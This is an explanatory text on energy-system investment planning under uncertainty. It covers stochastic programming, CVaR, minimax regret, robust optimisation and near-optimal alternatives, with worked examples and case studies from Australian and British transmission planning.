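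Imperfect forecasts are worth much less. Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not a shock is coming. When it predicts a shock, the chance of one rises to 50%, and the planner builds clean plants. When it predicts none, the chance falls to about 6%, and the planner builds gas. The average cost is 116, so the forecast is worth 5.4. With this forecast, the planner never buys the sites, because a good enough forecast can replace a flexible investment.

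The option value of an investment is how much it lowers the average cost by allowing a better decision later. Without the sites, the planner's best choice would be gas, at an average cost of 124. The sites cost 8 in every case and save 53 in a shock, or 10.6 on average, so their option value is 2.6. This value is highest, at about 6.5, when the chance of a shock is 27%. Gas and early clean plants then cost the same on average, so a planner without the sites has the hardest choice.

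The option works only if the region can build quickly after the shock. If slow permits or scarce equipment raised the cost in a shock from 175 to more than 188, gas would again be cheaper on average. A planner should therefore check build-rate limits and lead times before paying for such an option.

### From two stages to a scenario tree

Long-term planners make decisions repeatedly, so they arrange scenarios in a tree. Each node represents one period and everything that has happened so far, and its branches represent what could happen next. A scenario is a path from the first node to a node in the last period.

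In the example, a region that has had no shock after ten years could keep the sites, sell them or start building. This decision can depend on what happened in those ten years but not on whether a shock comes in year 15. *Stochastic Programming (SP) basics* gives the general rule that scenarios passing through the same node must have the same decisions there.

With one set of decisions for each node, the planning problem becomes

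$$
\min\ \sum_n \pi_n\,\frac{\mathrm{CAPEX}_n+\mathrm{OPEX}_n}{(1+d)^{\,t_n}},\qquad
K_n=K_{a(n)}+x_{a(n)}
$$

where *π* is the probability of reaching node *n*, *t* is the number of years from the start, and *a*(*n*) is the node just before *n*. The second equation, which leaves out retirements, says that the capacity at a node is what existed one period earlier plus what the planner ordered then. If the tree splits after the order, the new line or plant appears on every branch, including those where nobody needs it. The model takes this into account when it decides whether to order.

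### Australia's transmission lines

Püschel-Løvengreen, Mhanna and colleagues (2023) compared a scenario tree with the more usual method of planning for each scenario separately in *Assessing flexibility, risk, and resilience in low-carbon power system planning*, written for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They used the market operator's 2022 data and 34 candidate transmission lines. The model chose only transmission lines, because generation and storage followed the operator's plan.

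The operator had given its four scenarios probabilities of 4% (slow change), 29% (progressive change), 50% (step change) and 17% (a "hydrogen superpower" with large exports). In the tree, the country could move to a faster scenario every five years, but never to a slower one. This produced 32 nodes and 18 paths between 2022 and 2037. Each line took five years to build.

For the comparison, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues found the cheapest plan for each path and calculated each plan's cost on all 18 paths. They then chose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is a plan's extra cost over the best plan for the path that occurs. Costs are in Australian dollars and cover 20 years of operation and new lines.

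| | Stochastic plan | Plan chosen by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lines started in 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| Average cost | $22.9 billion | About $24.4 billion |
| Cost on the plan's worst path | $25.1 billion | About $29 billion |

The stochastic plan's lower average cost is expected, because the stochastic program minimises this average using the same tree and probabilities that the comparison uses to judge both plans. Its average cost could not be higher by more than the solver's margin of error. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it depends heavily on hydrogen. If the hydrogen scenario starts at once, the regret-based plan costs about $8 billion more than the stochastic plan. This path has a probability of 17%, so it accounts for most of the $1.5 billion difference in average cost. A planner who thought large hydrogen exports unlikely would probably find a much smaller advantage for the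 stochastic plan.

The result for the worst path is stronger evidence because the stochastic program's objective did not guarantee it. Every candidate for the regret-based choice was the best plan for one particular path, so none was designed as a compromise. This probably explains the result, as it did in the three-option example.

The comparison also favours the stochastic plan because that plan can change at each node, while the other stays fixed for 20 years. In practice, operators revise their plans, and British planners apply the regret rule mainly to lines that need an immediate decision. In *Flexible planning of low-carbon power systems under deep uncertainty*, written for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, Puschel-Lovengreen, Mhanna and Mancarella acknowledge that operators apply the rule differently and that the paper's probabilities for moving between scenarios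 are illustrative.

The level of detail within each year also mattered. The main runs represented each year by six sample weeks. When Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues used only one week, the model produced a cheaper plan, but when they tested that plan on all six weeks, it left about 3.2 terawatt-hours of demand unmet on one path. Cutting the number of weeks to make room for more scenarios can therefore lead to a worse plan.

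### Giving the worst cases more weight

Minimising average cost treats an extra billion in a disaster as no worse than an extra billion in a good year. A planner who wants to give more weight to disasters can add a measure of risk. The most common choice in this kind of planning is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst share of cases, such as the worst fifth or the worst 5%. A related measure, value at risk, gives only the cost at which that worst share begins, so it does not reflect how high costs rise beyond that point.

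In the three-option example, the shock has a 20% chance, so the worst fifth of cases is all shock cases. CVaR is then 220 for gas, 140 for early clean plants and 175 for securing sites. If the shock had a 10% chance, the worst fifth would be half shock cases and half no-shock cases, and CVaR for gas would be 160.

The planner then minimises a mixture of the two measures:

$$
(1-\beta)\times\text{average cost}+\beta\times\text{CVaR}
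$$

The weight *β* runs from 0, for a planner who cares only about the average, to 1, for one who cares only about the worst cases. Securing sites scores 121.4 + 53.6*β* and early clean plants score 132 + 8*β*, so early clean plants have the lower, better score once *β* exceeds about 0.23. In this example, that weight has the same effect as raising the chance of a shock from 20% to 39%, the upper limit found earlier. A planner unsure how to choose *β* can instead ask whether they would be comfortable acting as if the shock were almost twice as likely as they believe.

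CVaR is popular partly because a computer can handle it easily. For the worst share 1 − *α* of cases, with cost *C*ₛ in scenario *s*,

$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\ \Bigl\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_s p_s\max(0,\,C_s-\eta)\Bigr\}
$$

This adds one variable and a few simple constraints per scenario, so a linear model stays linear. *Two-stage stochastic programs*, a tutorial for the open-source modelling software JuMP, shows how to do it.

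Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues added CVaR for the worst 5% of cases to their Australian model, using the version with one sample week. They compared the results with a plan that minimised only average cost.

| Weight on the worst 5% | Change in CVaR | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −$1.87 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| 100% | −$1.87 billion | +$1.86 billion |

As the weight on the worst 5% of cases rose, the model started more lines in 2022, mainly along the corridor between Queensland and New South Wales. Raising the weight from 75% to 100% cost more than $1.5 billion and added almost no protection. At 100%, costs in the other 95% of cases no longer affect the model's choices. A planner should therefore try several weights to find where further protection becomes expensive.

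Adding batteries to the options reduced CVaR by another $140 million. But the solver stopped once its result was within 1%, or roughly $200 million, of the best possible one, so this reduction could come from where the solver stopped rather than from the batteries.

### Protecting power lines against storms

Planners can also apply CVaR to unmet demand instead of cost. *Resilience-driven Planning of Electric Power Systems Against Extreme Weather Events* (Poudyal, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2023) does this to decide how to protect a standard test grid with 73 network points, 120 lines and transformers, and 8.55 gigawatts of demand.

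They simulated 1,000 patterns of storm damage at each of 49 wind speeds, or 49,000 scenarios in all. For each wind speed, they kept the scenario whose loss was closest to the average, which left 49. Before the storm, the planner chose which lines to bury or enlarge, where to add small local generators, and how much power each existing plant should produce. After the storm, the operator could adjust the plants' output, limited by how fast each plant can change it.

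| Strategy | Average unmet demand, MW | Average in the worst 5% of cases, MW |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment after the storm | 319 | 4,588 |
| Adjust plants after the storm | 162 | 3,028 |
| Also prepare plant output for storms | 159 | 2,966 |
| Invest up to $0.5 billion, minimise the average | 120 | 2,635 |
| Invest up to $0.5 billion, focus on the worst cases | 128 | 2,544 |
| Invest up to $3 billion, minimise the average | 50 | 1,612 |
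| Invest up to $3 billion, focus on the worst cases | 78 | 1,453 |

Post-storm adjustments to the plants halved average unmet demand without any investment. A model that omitted this recourse would have counted the improvement as a benefit of new equipment.

With $3 billion to spend, focusing on the worst cases (a weight of 95% on CVaR) reduced unmet demand in those cases by 10%, but average unmet demand was 55% higher than under the plan that minimised the average. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a very large blackout is than several small ones. The model cannot show whether the $3 billion is worth spending, because it uses a fixed budget and puts no price on unmet demand.

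Of the three investments, burying lines helped most and enlarging them helped least. However, the result is biased towards burial because the model assumes that a protected line never fails. The model also assumes that storms damage only lines, but in Texas in 2021 the main problem was frozen power stations and gas wells, which burying lines would not have prevented.

Another weakness is that Poudyal and colleagues' scenarios use an average loss for each wind speed, which leaves out the worst damage patterns at that speed. CVaR is supposed to measure these cases, so the true risk is probably higher than the table shows.

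### When the tree grows too large

Scenario trees grow exponentially. If four uncertain conditions can each take three levels, every node has 81 branches, and after four rounds of decisions the tree has about 43 million paths. Even the modest Australian tree produced a problem with more than 21 million variables, which took up to 17.5 hours to solve on 30 processors. In the version with one sample week, allowing investment in batteries as well as lines more than tripled the solution time.

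With only two stages, a planner can draw a random sample of scenarios and solve the problem for that sample. Shapiro (2021), in *Topics in Stochastic Programming*, explains that this gives reasonably accurate answers for many linear problems, no matter how many scenarios are possible. It works much less well with several stages, because the number of scenarios needed grows much faster. One practical compromise is to use a rolling horizon and solve a two-stage problem in each round.

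Decomposition is another way to deal with size. It splits a large problem into smaller ones that a computer can solve separately. The most common version in energy planning, Benders decomposition, works as follows:

1. A main problem proposes how much capacity to build, using a rough estimate of operating costs.
2. A separate problem for each scenario finds the actual cost of operating that capacity, and how much this cost would change with a little more or less of each technology.
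3. The main problem uses these results to improve its estimate, then proposes a new plan.
4. The process stops when the best plan found so far costs only slightly more than the lowest cost that could still be possible.

The proposals tend to jump between extremes, for example from almost no wind power to far too much. In *Double interior-point regularization for large-scale capacity expansion*, Göke and Sansavini (2026) reduce these jumps by keeping each proposal near the best plan found so far and away from the corners of what the constraints allow. They tested the method on models of a carbon-free Europe with up to 33 regions. The power-sector version covered 20 weather years hour by hour. On the largest problems, the method generally needed 30% to 50% fewer rounds than the best existing alternative.

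Most of the largest runs, which covered the whole energy system, still did not reach the target gap of 0.1% within the five-day limit. This is less serious than it sounds, because one run with the older method stopped at 0.34%, tighter than the 1% the Australian study accepted, and errors in fuel prices or demand will usually be far larger.

A planner can also save time by not solving every scenario in every round. In *Surrogate-based prioritization of sub-problems for Benders decomposition in energy planning*, Yu, Jürgens and Göke (2026) use a quick approximation to predict which scenario has the least accurate cost estimate in the main problem, and solve that scenario first. This cut solution time by 33% with four scenarios and 55% with ten. The average saving was only 19% when several computers worked in parallel, since they can already solve many scenarios at once.

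*Power System Transition Planning* (2025) uses stochastic dual dynamic programming for problems with many stages, in a test case based on planning practice in Alberta, Canada. The technique works like Schmidt's method for valuing stored hydrogen and avoids listing every path.

### Rare events and events nobody listed

Faster methods let planners include more scenarios, but planners still need a probability for each one. In the large European models, only the weather is treated as uncertain. Planners have to guess the probability of an embargo or a sudden change of policy.

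A small change in that number can reverse the decision. Suppose the region in the three-option example also faces a possible blockade, which would add 1,000 to the cost of securing sites or building gas but nothing to the cost of building clean plants early. Securing sites then has the lowest average cost only if the chance of a blockade is below about 1.1%. A planner who guesses 0.5% would secure the sites, while one who guesses 2% would build clean plants now. Planners can't determine which guess is better because no historical record is long enough.

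Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a rare event to the Australian tree. The event raised demand and cut solar output in Victoria, Tasmania and South Australia for ten hours. In the hydrogen scenario, the model brought forward a 1,930-megawatt link between Victoria and New South Wales when the event came every year, but instead brought forward a 750-megawatt link between Victoria and Tasmania when it came every five years. Average cost changed by at most 0.05% in every case, far less than the solver's 1% tolerance, so some of the differences between the plans may be accidental.

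The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation that contributed to the CSIRO report, suggests avoiding such probabilities. Its method sets a limit on the damage or disruption the planner will accept across a set of extreme events, then tightens that limit step by step to show what each improvement costs. Someone still has to choose the events and the limit, but a government can more sensibly debate how long a blackout it will tolerate than whether a blockade has a 0.5% or a 2% chance.

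The probabilities of the listed scenarios add up to 100%, so an event that nobody lists gets a probability of zero. Shapiro points out that the actual future will certainly differ from every scenario in the tree, so the tree's later decisions may not apply. The first decisions are still usable, but the planner should check how they would perform in futures outside the tree. If demand collapsed, for example, a region that had only secured sites could sell them, while one that had built early would own plants it didn't need. But the sites would be much less useful if fuel supplies stopped before anyone could build on them.

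## Choosing investments when probabilities cannot be trusted

A planner who can't tell whether a blockade has a 0.5% or a 2% chance can leave out the probability and compare how badly each plan could turn out. Several decision rules do this, but they can lead to different investments because they differ in which bad outcomes they count and how heavily they weight them.

### Minimax regret, step by step

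The best-known of these rules is minimax regret, which British planners call least worst regret. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret, its extra cost over the best plan for the same scenario, is smallest. For the three options in the fuel-shock example, this takes four steps:

1. Find the lowest cost in each scenario. Without a shock it is 100, for gas. With a shock it is 140, for early clean plants.
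2. Subtract that figure from the cost of every option in the same scenario.
3. Write down each option's largest regret.
4. Choose the option with the smallest one.

| Option | Regret, no shock | Regret, shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas now | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Early clean build | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Secure sites and grid now, build later | 8 | 35 | 35 |

Minimax regret favors building clean plants early, although securing sites had the lowest average cost when the chance of a shock was 20%. Securing sites has a regret of 35 if a shock occurs, and the rule gives that figure full weight however unlikely the shock is.

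### How a rejected option can change the choice

Now suppose someone adds a fourth option, doing nothing, which costs 90 without a shock and 300 with one.

| Option | Regret, no shock | Regret, shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Gas now | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Early clean build | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Secure sites and grid now, build later | 18 | 35 | 35 |

A planner who follows the rule would reject doing nothing, because that option's largest regret is 160. But including it lowers the best cost in the no-shock case from 100 to 90, which adds 10 to every other option's regret in that case. The rule now favors securing sites, with a largest regret of 35, over early clean plants, with 40, even though neither option's costs have changed.

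Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if a plan is cheaper than every other plan in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. To make gas the choice in the original table, for example, they could add a scheme that supposedly costs 20 without a shock and 230 with one. The largest regrets would then be 80 for gas, 88 for securing sites, 90 for the new scheme and 110 for early clean plants. This is a practical danger when companies propose the projects and supply the cost estimates.

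The rule can also give different answers when the same projects are judged separately and together. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, building a project costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while not building it costs nothing in A and 4 in B. Judged alone, the project should go ahead, because the largest regret is 3 if it is built and 4 if it isn't. With two identical projects, the largest regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building one. A planner who considers them together therefore builds only one, although the projects don't affect each other's costs.

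Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule based on regrets varies smoothly with them and is never affected by rejected options, it amounts to minimising average cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to remove the influence of rejected options completely therefore has to accept probabilities, at least implicitly.

### Why planners still use it

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the options a planner turned down are relevant to regret. If the region could have done nothing and no shock comes, its customers have overpaid by 40 for early clean plants rather than 30. Anderson and Zachary cite eight axioms from the economist Jörg Stoye that together lead to minimax regret. One of them allows a rejected option to change the decision only if it beats every existing option in at least one scenario. Doing nothing meets this condition because it is the cheapest choice if no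 shock comes. On this view, the remedy is to check that every option on the list is real and honestly priced.

Minimax regret also avoids a problem with the simpler rule of minimising the highest cost. Suppose a third scenario, a severe depression, makes gas cost 400, early clean plants 401 and securing sites 405. A planner who looks only at the highest cost would choose gas to save 1 in the depression, even though gas could lose 80 in a fuel shock. The regrets in the depression are only 0, 1 and 5, so minimax regret still selects early clean plants. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, and found that minimax regret gave an average cost about 4% lower.

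Public bodies have another reason to use the rule. Their decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular companies, and a fixed procedure without subjective probabilities makes them less open to suspicions of favouritism. But the planner must still use judgement to choose the scenarios.

Weighted regret makes some of that judgement explicit. The planner multiplies each regret by a weight for its scenario before looking for the largest. In the original three-option table, securing sites is the best choice when the weight on the shock is between about 9% and 46%. The range for average cost is narrower, at 15% to 39%, because that method adds the weighted regrets together instead of considering only the largest. With a weight of 12%, for example, the planner would secure sites, even though gas would be cheaper on average if the shock had a 12% probability. The planner can therefore use the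 weights to test the choice but shouldn't read them as ordinary probabilities.

### Britain's transmission lines

NESO uses least worst regret to decide which transmission projects to speed up, as described in its *Options Assessments* (2025). Ofgem approved the method for the latest update of the network plan in its *Approval of NESO's tCSNP2 Refresh Methodology*. NESO first finds the best delivery year for each project in every scenario. If the earliest possible year is best in some scenarios but not all, NESO compares proceeding at full speed in the coming year with keeping the project available and accepting a delay of up to three years. The calculation allows later decisions to adapt to each scenario, so a project that goes ahead this year can still be slowed or stopped.

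NESO illustrates this with two projects and three scenarios. Its table gives the following present values, in millions of pounds.

| Choice for the coming year | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry project 1 only | 149 | 100 | 145 |
| Hurry project 2 only | 98 | 65 | 140 |
| Hurry both | 200 | 98 | 135 |
| Hurry neither | 47 | 68 | 150 |

NESO labels these figures as costs and concludes that it should hurry neither project, a choice whose largest regret is £15 million. The label is probably wrong. In scenario A, the best outcome is for both projects to arrive as early as possible, yet the table makes this the most expensive choice. Scenario B has a similar contradiction. If the figures are benefits, both scenarios make sense, and NESO should instead hurry both projects, again with a largest regret of £15 million. The numbers are illustrative, but a real regret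 table can be checked the same way. The choice with zero regret in a scenario should match the best delivery dates for that scenario.

When there are many projects, NESO may also assess the country region by region. As the example of the two identical projects shows, this could produce a different list from a single national assessment.

Under least worst regret, a line can be chosen because of one scenario alone. According to NESO, the energy regulator Ofgem worried in 2016 that using least worst regret with a scenario called Gone Green could lead to recommendations for unnecessary lines. NESO now looks more closely at any project that only one scenario supports. NESO says it also uses weighted regret, which it developed with the University of Melbourne, to help its committee discuss marginal projects. It tries many combinations of weights and records which choice comes out best under each.

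### What regret contributed to a capacity auction

Britain also uses least worst regret to decide how much generating capacity to buy in auctions held about one and four years before the capacity is needed. The regret is the value of the electricity customers go without if too little is bought, or the cost of the unneeded plants if too much is bought.

In 2026, NESO advised ministers to buy 5.0 gigawatts for 2027/28 in the one-year-ahead auction. The regret calculation gave 4.6 gigawatts, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). NESO added 0.4 gigawatts as a "risk premium" to keep reliability at the level of its previous year's advice. It recommended 41.4 gigawatts for 2030/31.

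According to the panel, a premium is needed because NESO now handles more of the uncertainty through random simulation, which leaves fewer scenarios and variations in the regret calculation. A theorem in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) helps explain why this matters. If the planner is choosing a single quantity and the cost curves are convex (they bend upwards, as they usually do for such problems), two extreme scenarios determine the answer. The others have no effect unless they become more extreme.

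Suppose a country might need 40, 41, 42, 43 or 46 gigawatts. Each surplus gigawatt costs 1, and each missing gigawatt costs 3. The largest regret is smallest where the two extremes balance:

$$
1\times(x-40)=3\times(46-x),\qquad x=44.5
$$

Rearranging the three middle scenarios would not change the result, but removing the 46-gigawatt scenario would lower the answer to 42.25. Deciding whether a scenario is too extreme to include therefore affects the result more than refining the middle ones. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner must choose several quantities, the number of decisive scenarios is at most one more than the number of quantities. This limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a particular power line.

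The panel supported the premium but wanted a more formal basis for it. The official standard allows an average of three hours of supply shortfall a year, but in practice the auctions have aimed for fewer. The values for lost electricity and new plants are both more than ten years old. The panel also pointed out that a blackout would damage NESO's reputation, while NESO pays nothing for surplus capacity. It found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited this position. NESO set the premium to match earlier advice, so the final figure reflects past practice as well as regret.

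### Britain moves away from regret

NESO commissioned a review of the decision rule for its next network plan, due in 2028. In *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) recommended replacing that rule with robust Bayesian analysis. The planner calculates each plan's average cost under many different sets of scenario probabilities, then looks for a plan that is cheapest or nearly cheapest under every plausible set. Zachary, a member of the team, had already criticised least worst regret in his 2016 paper.

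Palmer and colleagues tested both methods on data resembling a past network assessment, with five possible projects, 32 combinations of them and four scenarios. Building all five had the smallest worst regret, £1.5 million, and the lowest average cost in 99.4% of the probability sets. They then raised the cost of this plan by £10 million, or 0.04%, in one scenario. Least worst regret and the new method both now favoured leaving out one project, but the new method also showed that the decision was close, since the four-project plan had the lowest average cost in only 57% of the probability sets.

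The switch did little harm. The £10 million change was 0.04% of the total cost, which implies a total of about £25 billion, and the four-project plan was never more than about £5 million worse than the best one. A planner who sees only which plan ranked first would not know this, so any recommendation should include the size of the difference.

Palmer and colleagues misleadingly call the 99.4% and 57% "confidence". These figures are shares of the probability sets tested, much like the shares of sampled scenarios in the Belgian study. In the three-option example, if the planner tests chances of a shock spread evenly from 0 to 100%, early clean plants are the cheapest option in 61% of tests, mainly because a shock is more likely than not in half of them. If the planner tests only chances between 10% and 30%, securing sites is cheapest in about 74% of tests and early clean plants never are.

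NESO did not adopt this recommendation in the electricity appraisal it published a year later. In its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), NESO describes comparing costs and benefits to choose a network for a single government-approved pathway. It may then vary assumptions such as construction costs, delivery dates or weather years, if the plan's governance bodies prioritise these tests and Ofgem approves them. It may also test the network against other pathways. Ofgem accepted the method with conditions in its *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*. Using a single pathway avoids the arguments about regret, but gives every other future no weight in the main calculation. The optional tests against other pathways are therefore the main protection against relying on the wrong pathway.

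NESO's *Beyond 2030* (2026) recommends developing 43 network projects for the 2030s, which NESO will recheck against the government's chosen pathway. According to NESO (2026), a one-year delay to the recommended network could add as much as £7.5 billion to net transmission costs, a two-year delay as much as £15.4 billion, and a three-year delay as much as £24.8 billion. These figures cover one kind of regret, the cost of building too late. A fair test would compare them with the cost of lines that turn out to be unnecessary.

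### Australia's choice of scenarios

Australia's planners rely more openly on judgements of likelihood. Its market operator set the scenario weights for the 2026 plan after consulting 25 energy-sector representatives, according to AEMO (2025). AER guidelines give the operator some freedom in selecting the final path, but the path must have a net benefit in the most likely scenario, and the operator must balance the risks of investing too much, too little, too early or too late. A regret table measures these same mistakes, but the guidelines don't require the operator to base its choice on the worst one. Puschel-Lovengreen and colleagues count both plain and weighted regret among the methods planners use worldwide.

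The latest dispute in Australia was about which futures the operator should consider. All the paths it considers meet the governments' energy and emission targets. A critic argued that this could lead to unnecessary transmission lines if power stations are delayed, and asked for scenarios with different policies, including one without state or national policy constraints. The AEMC, which makes the market rules, proposed keeping the existing approach in its draft decision (AEMC, 2026). In its final decision in July (AEMC, 2026), it kept the approach but told the operator to strengthen its tests of other assumptions.

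The commission's reason was that the operator would otherwise have to judge whether governments will meet their targets, and that people would contest this judgement. This is the usual argument for avoiding probabilities. But if every scenario meets the targets, no regret table can include the cost of a line built for wind farms that are never built because a government missed its target. The extra tests can show that cost, but they help only if the operator is willing to change the plan in response.

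### Robust optimisation

Regret requires a list of complete scenarios. In robust optimisation, the planner instead lists what could go wrong and limits how many of these things can happen at once. All the combinations within the limit form the uncertainty set, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost in the worst of them:

$$
\min_x\Bigl\{c\,x+\max_{u\in U}\ \min_{y\in Y(x,u)} q\,y\Bigr\},\qquad
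U=\Bigl\{u\in\{0,1\}^J:\ \sum_j u_j\le\Gamma\Bigr\}
$$

The planner first chooses the investments *x*, at cost *c*. Then the worst combination of events *u* occurs, with at most *Γ* of the *J* possible events. The operator responds with adjustments *y*, at cost *q*, chosen from the set *Y* of those possible at that point, to limit the damage as cheaply as possible with the equipment that still works. Without the last "min", the planner would have to pay in advance for problems that the operator could solve more cheaply later.

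Suppose a region has just enough capacity in normal times. Three things can go wrong: a 4-gigawatt nuclear station fails, a fuel cut-off stops 3 gigawatts of gas plants, or demand rises by 2 gigawatts. The region can build more gas plants for 0.5 billion per gigawatt, but a fuel cut-off would stop these too. Plants with their own fuel stocks cost 0.8 billion per gigawatt. Shortages are expensive enough that the region should always prevent them.

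If only one event can happen at a time, the computer finds the best plan in three rounds:

1. It starts with no events and builds nothing. A search for the worst event finds the nuclear failure, which leaves a shortage of 4 gigawatts.
2. It adds this event to its list and builds 4 gigawatts of gas plants, the cheapest protection. The worst event is now the fuel cut-off, which stops the new plants too and leaves the region 3 gigawatts short.
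3. It plans for both events and builds 3 gigawatts with fuel stocks and 1 gigawatt of gas, for 2.9 billion. The search finds no event that causes a shortage, so the process stops.

This method is called column-and-constraint generation. Each round adds the worst case found so far and a separate set of later adjustments for that case. The method is useful because the number of combinations of events grows fast, but a few of them often determine the plan. With 30 possible events and a limit of three at once, there are 4,526 combinations.

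Raising the limit shows how much more protection costs:

| Events that can happen at once | New gas plants | New plants with fuel stocks | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 GW | 3 GW | 2.9 billion |
| Two | 0 | 7 GW | 5.6 billion |
| Three | 0 | 9 GW | 7.2 billion |

Later adjustments can replace some of this equipment. If factories agree to cut their demand by 1 gigawatt in an emergency for a payment of 0.1 billion, protection against any single event costs 2.2 billion, including the payment, instead of 2.9 billion.

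The weak point is the limit on the number of events. A planner who sets it at one because events seem unrelated will be unprepared if the same storm stops both the nuclear station and the gas supply, so events with a common cause should count as one. If the limit is too high, the region pays for protection in every future, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. The planner can't use the model to decide whether protecting against a second event is worth 2.7 billion.

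### Using a range of probabilities

Distributionally robust planning lies between trusting one set of probabilities and ignoring them all. The planner specifies a range of plausible probabilities and chooses the plan with the lowest average cost under the least favourable ones. In the three-option example, a shock makes every option more expensive, so the least favourable probability is always the highest one allowed. If the chance of a shock is between 10% and 30%, the highest average costs are 136 for gas, 133 for early clean plants and 128.1 for securing sites, so the planner secures sites. If the range extends to 50%, the planner builds early clean plants, which cost 135 on average, against 141.5 for securing sites. If the true chance is actually 20%, that choice costs 10.6 more on average than securing sites. For weather or equipment failures, a planner can base the range on how far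 the true probabilities might plausibly differ from the historical record. For an embargo, the range is still a judgement, but people who can't agree on a single probability may agree on a range.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a version for planners who can only rank scenarios. The planner chooses a few core scenarios and groups each with more extreme ones, which must be less likely than the core scenario. An extreme scenario can then influence the plan without deciding it alone. If a group has two scenarios, the extreme one can never receive more than half of the group's probability.

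### Plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest

All these rules compare plans that somebody has already thought of or that a model has selected as the best for some purpose. Energy models often contain very different plans with almost the same cost, and one of these may withstand surprises much better than the cheapest. A planner can search for them as follows:

1. Find the cheapest plan, and decide how much more than its cost is acceptable.
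2. Keep total cost below that limit, and ask the model for a plan that relies as little as possible on the technologies and places used so far.
3. Repeat until new plans stop adding much variety.
4. Run every plan through the same set of shocks, and keep the one that performs acceptably in the most cases.

*Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality* (Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2022) applies such a search to the whole European energy system. The model had 98 network points and two-hour time steps, and each design had to supply electricity, heat, transport and industry without fossil fuels or energy imports. The search found 441 designs that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest.

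| Feature | Range across the 441 designs |
|---|---|
| Share of available biofuel used | 0% to 100% |
| Share of heat supplied by electricity | 4% to 100% |
| Share of road transport that is electric | 53% to 100% |
| Output capacity of all storage | 0.03 to 11 terawatts |
| Wind and solar output left unused | 0% to 6% |

In this model, Europe can therefore do without biofuel but needs a good deal of electric transport. Having that option is useful if biofuel supplies might fail, but without biofuel, Europe would have to heat most buildings with electricity and charge cars when power is plentiful. Pickering and colleagues compared nine features that people might want to keep low, such as biofuel use, storage and imports between countries, and found that at most four could be close to their lowest values in the same design.

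The ranges show what is possible but not how likely it is. Pickering and colleagues deliberately looked for unusual designs, so the number of designs that use a technology isn't evidence of how good it is. Their main runs use demand and weather from 2018 and model only the finished system, not the years of building that lead to it. A planner would still have to check that industry could build the chosen design in time.

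The three-option example shows why the cost limit matters. Suppose a planner expects no shock and searches for plans within 10% of the cheapest. Securing sites costs 8% more than gas, so the search finds it, and a later stress test would show that it saves 45 in a shock. A 5% limit would have excluded it. Early clean plants cost 30% more, so both limits exclude them, even though they are by far the cheapest option if the shock comes. Repeating the search under a second forecast would find them.

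### Which rule fits which kind of ignorance

Brockway, Wang and Dunn (2022), in *Climate-aware decision-making*, distinguish levels of uncertainty by how much a planner can quantify. At the first level, the planner has a good estimate with a small margin of error. At the second, the planner has reliable probabilities. At the third, the planner can rank the possibilities by likelihood but can't assign them reliable probabilities. A planner can likewise choose a decision rule based on how much is known.

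| What the planner knows | Suitable rule | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable probabilities | Lowest average cost, with extra weight on bad cases if needed | Someone guesses the chance of a rare event, and the guess decides the plan |
| A range or ranking of probabilities | Distributionally robust planning, or a sweep of the plausible range | The range is so wide that the worst scenario decides everything |
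| Credible scenarios, but no agreement on how likely they are | Minimax regret | An extreme scenario or an unrealistic option decides the plan |
| What can fail and roughly how badly, but not how often | Robust optimisation | The limit ignores common causes, or makes the region pay for very unlikely combinations |
| Several plans cost about the same, and the cost estimates are rough | Near-optimal alternatives, followed by stress tests | The cost limit excludes the sturdiest plan, or the tests include too few kinds of shock |

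Planners often know more about some uncertainties than others. They may have good probabilities for the weather, a plausible range for demand and no useful number for an embargo. It makes sense to average over the weather years within each scenario, then compare the scenarios by regret or test a range of probabilities for them. This approach uses the decades of weather data and avoids inventing a precise probability for an embargo, which would look as well supported as the weather probabilities.

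A second rule is also worth applying to the few best plans. If both rules select the same plan, the planner can spend less time defending the choice of rule. If they select different plans, the planner should find the assumption that causes the difference. In the original three-option example, average cost and minimax regret both select early clean plants only if the chance of a shock is above about 39%. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still be able to judge whether it is above that level.

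## Deciding what to build now, what to keep open and when to review

A plan to 2050 may contain hundreds of investments, but the planner has to decide on only a few of them this year. Identifying those few is difficult. Whether an investment can wait depends partly on how many scenarios it is needed in and partly on how long it takes to build.

### Sorting investments by when they become urgent

A planner can turn a pile of model results into a list of decisions in five steps:

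1. List the first investments in every good plan the models produced. Include compromise plans, such as those from stochastic programming, as well as the cheapest plan for each scenario.
2. For each technology and place, find the smallest amount that appears in nearly all of these plans. Build that amount now.
3. For anything above that amount, subtract the lead time from the date when the system might need it. If the result falls after the next review, postpone the decision.
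4. If it falls before the next review, look for a cheap step that would shorten the lead time, such as buying a site, obtaining a permit, reserving a grid connection or ordering a spare transformer.
5. If no such step exists, decide now, using whichever decision rule fits what is known.

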